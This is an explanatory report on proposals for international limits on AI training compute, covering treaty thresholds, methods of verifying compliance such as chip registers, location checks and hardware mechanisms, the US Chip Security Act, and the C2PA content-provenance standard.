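*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a global limit, and gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial limit. It also proposes an international council, export controls and limits built into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a periodic licence to keep running, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips.

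The paper compares this with income tax, where employers withhold tax before they pay wages and auditors look for mistakes later. Chip licences and built-in caps would likewise block most violations in advance. Auditors would look for the rest, and regulators could fine data centres or seize illicit chips.

With such chips, an agreement would depend less on each member's goodwill. However, according to the paper, many of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Data centres already hold millions of chips without them, and a government that planned to cheat would keep its old chips.

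### A ban on the largest training runs

The If Anyone Builds It treaty would be open to all states and would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its members would have to:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP;
- report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, with all the training code, and pause them if the agency finds worrying capabilities;
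- move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, so that the agency can monitor it;
- restrict research that would make AI training more efficient.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller MIRI proposal with the same limits. It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cap the training compute of new models at about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's. People could keep using existing models.

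A cluster small enough to avoid registration is too slow to break the training ban in a useful time, at least at first. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s, the registration limit, perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would need five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the agency suspected a hidden site, it could demand entry within 24 hours. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed. Countries that joined could own and make AI chips under supervision without facing such an attack. The commentary on *If Anyone Builds It* calls this a "positive incentive", though a government outside the treaty might well see it as a threat.

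A council of 15 would decide most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so the other members could order an inspection in the United States or China over its objection. Neither country seems likely to accept that. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council consists at first of the United States and China alone and acts by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, and each would have to rely partly on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating.

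Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and expose secrets to inspectors, and that neither government is worried enough to sign it. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips domestically and telling the other side about major training runs in advance. Lifland and colleagues see a case for beginning with American domestic limits. They think these would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

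### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

Belfield and MIRI both borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Most of its members have given up nuclear weapons and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The comparison with AI works well for equipment. Both technologies have peaceful and dangerous uses, and both need large, expensive facilities with specialised suppliers. The AI supply chain is even narrower. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods under joint nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

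The nuclear analogy works badly for quantities. For decades the IAEA has treated about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as enough for a bomb, and inspectors don't expect new research to cut that to a few grams. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as algorithms improve. A thief can also copy a finished model, but not a warhead. MIRI's proposal would control hardware because software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes".

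The political bargain would also differ from that of the NPT, which let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. A ban on large training runs would require the leading countries to stop while they were ahead. START, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, is a closer precedent, although frontier models, unlike warheads, earn revenue.

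Enforcement has been a weak point of the nuclear system. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Trager and colleagues also note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain technological secrets. They would have national regulators deal with the AI companies, so that foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal secrets. Governments may find this plan easier to accept, but it leaves each of them largely responsible for policing its own industry.

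How much it matters that some countries stay outside an agreement depends on how bad a single failure would be. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gets credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining and North Korea built them after leaving. If one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, an AI treaty with a similar record would be useless, which is why their proposed treaty allows military strikes. Someone who expects serious but survivable accidents can accept an agreement that sometimes fails and is enforced with trade penalties.

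### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

A threshold in FLOP limits capability only as long as the relation between the two stays roughly the same, and it has been changing quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then related the scores to training compute:

C = k log F + b

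C is a model's score, F is its training FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score a year later with about a sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 3 × 10²⁴, in two years. That is below both the EU's threshold and the old American one. After another year it will need about 5 × 10²³, below even the threshold for the ban in the draft treaty.

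The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, the yearly improvement ranged from none to 50-fold. The estimate may also be wrong for small training runs, because Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithms improve equally fast at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) points out that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. If so, dangerous capabilities will reach small clusters more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

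Disclosures from Anthropic show that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses important models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026) and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

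backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Such plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster capable of dangerous training, and the number of capable clusters may be larger than their authors thought. Another user pointed out that McCandlish's statement covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The old American threshold may therefore still cover the very best models, but that is little comfort if the ones just behind them are dangerous too.

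### Lower thresholds, capability tests and total compute

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, though McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently. In 2024, Belfield said the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. A regulator should raise the threshold as training runs grow if it wants to monitor the industry's leaders, but has to lower it as algorithms improve if it wants to control a particular dangerous capability.

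An international agreement would need to give someone the authority to change its compute threshold quickly. The European Commission can already amend the EU threshold without a full new law. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the agency's head could change the limits immediately for 30 days, and the council would have to approve the change for it to last longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models did.

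But a threshold can't keep falling forever. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 within three years, and a year or two later it would cover ordinary home computers. At a sixfold rate, it would fall below one H100 within two years. Hardware adds to the problem, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

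Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting ban must also restrict research into better algorithms. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is still the least convincing part of their plan, because a researcher can work out an idea on a laptop and one good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. AI systems may also soon do much of this research, and interviewing human researchers would not reveal what those systems had found.

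Capability triggers would replace or supplement the FLOP count with a measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026 that uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Companies would commit not to cross each agreed limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would automatically account for better algorithms, at least in initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but has reservations about using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve science problems.

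Testing the finished model would cover those skills, but only after training, which is the problem that led governments to use compute thresholds. The tests are also becoming less reliable. The evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). For now, capability tests seem more useful for deciding where to set a compute threshold than for replacing it.

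*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's total computing power that goes to making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose what shares went to this, to safety work and to serving customers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the capped share from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year.

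This cap deals with the technical objection better than a threshold on single training runs. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and all of them would count towards the cap, however small. Developers would also gain nothing by splitting a large run into pieces. Larsen and Dean proposed the cap for companies, but governments could put the same cap into a treaty. The auditors would then have to distinguish research from serving customers on chips that can do either, in data centres belonging to a rival state.

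## How compliance with a compute agreement could be checked

A government that limits its own companies' training runs will want proof that its rivals are limiting theirs. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes the exchange and proposes a way to monitor data centres.

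Verification means checking that another party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. With AI, the most convincing evidence is also the most secret. An inspector who could read everything on a rival's chips would know whether the rival had broken a limit, but could also copy its best model or learn what its military was working on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". A usable method has to show the inspecting state whether the other side complied and reveal almost nothing else.

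Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the job into parts. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. The other side would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work was within the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
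4. The state has no other large data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false declarations but only one in ten hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre.

Declaring where chips are located is easier than declaring what they are computing. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this identified targets. A declaration of what the chips are computing is more sensitive because it would contain the models and algorithms themselves.

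### How many chips and how much power

Suppose an agreement limits training to 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500 H100s

Sastry and colleagues' example uses 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, these chips draw about 41 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add perhaps a tenth, for a total of roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 average American homes use. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth of the chips and power, or 3,250 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

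*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites that use at least about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s on its slightly lower estimate of power per chip. A 45-megawatt site should therefore be visible unless its owner tries to hide it, but a 4.5-megawatt site could easily go unnoticed. This makes a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP look much easier to check by satellite than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

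A developer could narrow this margin by training for longer, since 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Better algorithms also narrow it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 45 megawatts to train today will take about 7.5 megawatts a year from now.

### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in working form, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The table shows the ratings for the mechanisms that matter most here.

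| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | What is inside a building | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Cloud billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Currently deployable |
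| Proof of training | How a developer produced a model | Requires R&D |
| Metering or off-switches in the chip | How much the chip has computed, with a way to stop it | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by cryptographic key | That every party agreed to a run | Speculative |

These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private. But taken together, they make a convincing case that a national regulator can do a lot with methods that already work, while a treaty between rivals would need several that nobody has built.

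### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A chip register gives each AI chip an identity number and records who holds it from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, so inspectors could realistically count new chips where they are made. Baker and colleagues suggest later checking random samples to see whether the chips are where their owners say, and possibly exempting people who own only a few.

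The record-keeping should cost little compared with the chips, which sell for around $30,000 each. Giving each chip an identity that nobody can forge is harder. One candidate is a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, but researchers still have to establish how secure and practical it is.

A register does not show what a chip is doing, and a new one would start with a large backlog of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates the size of this backlog using data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete about thirty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But the missing chips probably have many owners, so a million is only an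 upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers, which normally stand beside much larger buildings. In a test, one programme that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But at 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

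Major powers already operate satellites, which can observe a country without its permission. But *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 32,500 chips in the example fall within that range, so satellites alone cannot confirm that a state determined to hide chips is complying with even the higher limit.

Electricity records can narrow the search for large AI data centres if power companies cooperate. These data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also do this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would produce false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one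 by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare them with the register, look for undeclared rooms and check sealed cameras left on an earlier visit. They can also confirm that chips are switched off, which requires no access to anyone's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet.

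Inspections take staff time and are intrusive. Inspectors cannot watch every site continuously, and they cannot tell what a server computed last week by looking at it. There is some experience with protecting secrets from nuclear arms control, where the host country's representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visits.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully developed. Three depend on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The others use security features in the chips, taps on data centre networks, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. States could start with the human layers fairly quickly, because a large secret AI project would require many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's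 on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. But a state could assign the work to a small team under close surveillance, and the number of people it needs will fall as AI does more of the engineering.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can provide evidence of its own location by answering a message over the internet:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
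3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. The chip could be in Johor but not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow answer is little proof that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy.

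*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the method would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It still finds that the method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It recommends that a trusted third party run the servers.

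IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A location check covers only the first, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese laboratory were renting it remotely.

### The Chip Security Act and China's suspicion

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would give the Commerce Department one year, instead of 180 days, to impose the requirement.

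The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had become more urgent the week before, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

The Chip Security Act no longer requires electronic checks. A June text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. In the committee's version, periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism, and the Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that predictable visits give a smuggler the chance to prepare, which is why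 nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

On 8 December 2026 the bill appeared in the negotiated text of the annual defence legislation, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

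Chip companies have given mixed accounts of whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

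The Chinese government opposes location checks too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in it.

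The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, and nothing about the models or data on it. That description is fair, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust software that American law required an American company to install. John Villasenor of the University of California told Marketplace (2025) that many buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance.

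The bill would also be a poor model for a treaty because it is one-sided. It would help the US government locate exported chips but would not help anyone locate chips in the United States. In a mutual agreement, both sides would need to be able to check the servers, software and records.

### Records of what the chips did

Cloud billing records show how much computing each customer uses, and software can guess the type of work from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, the software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests assumed a cooperative data centre, and nobody has shown that the method works against an owner who disguises the work.

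Inspectors would get stronger evidence by repeating part of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the copy saved at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Researchers have not yet proved that this can detect every forged record. It is also difficult to repeat the training exactly, because the same computation can give slightly different results each time.

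An inspection must not let the inspector keep the developer's model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests using neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. The developer would submit its files to the centre, which would release little more than a pass or fail result.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to stop a developer from rewriting its records before such a check. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It can later pick some at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a neutral data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks will find at least one false record with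 probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The developer receives an optical copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not prevent the work itself. Someone would still have to make sure that no other connection bypassed the device.

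Sensors could help inspectors check for undeclared work inside data centres. Inspectors would use the chips' power use to estimate how much computing they had done, then subtract the declared work. The margin of error seriously limits this method. If the estimate is accurate to within 10 per cent, a company with 325,000 H100s could use the equivalent of 32,500 for undeclared work without being detected, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Baker and colleagues think a small margin might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

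### Guarantees built into the hardware

The most precise records would come from the chips. The H100 already supports confidential computing, which hides customers' work from the cloud provider, and it can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. The UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Under an agreement, chips could issue signed certificates identifying the code and data used to produce a model.

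Companies developed these features to reassure cloud customers, and they offer much less protection against a government that owns the chips and has its own laboratories. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the existing versions for AI chips do not cover work spread across several processors, which includes all frontier training.

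Other designs would limit what a chip can do. One would scatter about 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of operations. When its allowance ran out, a circuit would disable its part of the chip until a new signed licence arrived. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would seal the AI chip in a case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

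By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If development started in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and early 2034. It could be too late to impose the features on the whole industry by about 2032 on the paper's pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on its optimistic ones. Expert estimates in the UN brief vary even more, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

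Replacing the chips already in data centres would be faster, but Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million for research on FlexHEG designs in 2024.

A government might reject even a technically perfect feature if a rival's company designed it. Chinese officials would have to consider that an American chip might send out more than the agreed certificates or stop working in a crisis, and American officials would have similar doubts about a certificate from a Huawei chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a flaw hidden in the design or introduced at the factory more dangerous than tampering with finished chips, because it would affect a whole production run. The paper also proposes that the features need only make tampering detectable, as nuclear safeguards do. Remote off-switches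 raise the strongest objections, and one proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve the chips' operating licences.

Baker and colleagues expect separate devices, such as network taps and sensors, to be easier to trust than features built into chips. The two sides could design the devices together, publish the designs and take random samples apart. They could also fit the devices to existing chips. This seems a more realistic starting point for the United States and China than asking either to rely on features inside the other's processors.

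### Spread-out training, old stocks and Chinese factories

All these methods depend on knowing where the site is. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken satellite and power monitoring, since each site could be too small to detect. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. INTELLECT-1, an early 10-billion-parameter example trained on a trillion tokens of text, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. It is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models. If it does, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. A chip register would still help because somebody has to acquire the chips, and whistleblowers would still help because more sites usually involve more people.

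Unregistered chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. If every new chip goes into the register, the hidden stock will gradually wear out and become outdated. But China's hidden stock could be large. Smugglers have brought in Nvidia chips, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

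An American register would not include new chips from China's own factories. Location checks on Nvidia exports do not cover Huawei's processors, and the United States has no authority to count chips leaving the plants of SMIC, the Chinese foundry. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The difficulty is getting access to known factories. The paper proposes halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. China would have to accept that rule for SMIC, and it would probably demand the same access to the plants that make Nvidia's chips. Most of those plants are in Taiwan, and neither the Taiwanese nor the US government would welcome Chinese inspectors there.

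## The C2PA standard for recording where media came from

Content provenance requires less trust between rival governments than a compute agreement does, because nobody has to inspect a foreign chip factory. But it needs a shared format. A designer in Brazil might use an American tool to generate a picture of a flooded motorway and send it to an editor in Portugal, who crops it and adds a headline. If someone in Japan then posts it on a platform, that platform must be able to read the American tool's record.

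The best-known shared format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). More than 300 organisations and individuals were taking part by September 2025, when C2PA (2025) published a long reply to its critics. Anyone can use the standard without a licence fee. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials.

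### One picture from generator to viewer

If the designer's generator and the editor's software both support the standard, the record develops as follows:

1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and notes whether AI performed them.
2. It calculates a hash of the file and stores it as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires one in every record.
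3. It gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to that product. It can also add a signed date from a time-stamping service.
5. In Portugal, the editing program checks the record and notes the result. It then writes a second record, which lists the crop and the headline as actions and the original picture as an "ingredient". It adds a new hash and signs with its own key.
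6. In Japan, the viewer's app recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list. If everything matches, the app can display the picture's history.

The usual hash has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, so nobody can realistically alter the picture and keep the same hash. A forger could calculate a new hash for an altered picture but would need a trusted secret key to sign it.

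The history can have gaps. If the editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash no longer matches. She can still bring the picture into a program that does, and C2PA then treats the new signer as vouching for the crop. The Japanese viewer usually can't recheck the Brazilian original, because the file contains the original's record but not its data, so he has to rely on the editing program's check.

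A valid record shows that the file has not changed since a particular product signed it, but not that the scene is real or the caption is right. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking the signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood would still pass every test if someone reposted it as this morning's news.

### Restoring a lost record

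People often remove records without meaning to. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere was enough to remove its record, as was cropping. Platforms also compress or resize uploads, which produces a new file that may lack the record. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and use the picture itself to look it up.

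A watermark embeds an identifier in a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Software extracts the identifier and uses it to look up the picture's record. Fingerprinting does not alter the picture. The software calculates a description of the picture's features and searches the repository for a picture with a similar description. Because the search finds near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

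| Method | What a match shows | What it leaves open | Common ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A known product signed this exact file | Whether the scene or caption is true | Screenshots, compression, cropping |
| Watermark | The picture probably came from a tool that uses this mark | What anyone changed afterwards | Heavy editing, deliberate removal |
| Fingerprint | The picture resembles one in the repository | Whether it is the same picture | Large changes, no stored copy |

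The designer of a watermark has to choose between durability and false alarms. Suppose a mark contains 48 bits, and the detector reports a match if at least 40 of them are right. In an unmarked picture each bit is right by chance half the time, so the probability of a false match is:

[C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

C(48,40) is the number of ways to choose 40 bits out of 48. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would get about 165 false matches. If the detector required only 36 correct bits, the mark would survive more damage, but the platform would get about 36,000 false matches a day.

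Google says that its watermark, SynthID, survives cropping and compression, according to The Intercept (2026). When NewsGuard, which rates news sites, gave Google's Gemini chatbot five Gemini images with their watermarks removed, the chatbot identified all five as AI-generated, but five images are too few to establish much. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. Researchers have also shown that people can erase many invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model redraw it. Watermarks are therefore much more useful for recovering records that platforms routinely remove than for catching people who want to deceive.

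### What platforms do with the records

In October 2025, The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight social platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which viewers had to open the description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

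In a larger test the same month, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records for internal purposes without displaying anything to users. He expected more platforms to display labels in the coming months.

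He was largely right. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, explained some of these scores. Meta's generator did not use C2PA. It marked its pictures in an older metadata field that the IPTC had defined. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but different versions of it. The IPTC worked out which platform could read which mark:

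| Generator and its mark | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simpler C2PA record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google, more complex C2PA record | Yes | No | No |
| Meta, older IPTC field | No | Yes | Some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised output from two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67 per cent. These are all large American companies, and Google and Meta both sit on C2PA's steering committee. If they can't read one another's marks, an agreement between states to use C2PA would also have to specify a version and which fields platforms must read. The IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of mark for now.

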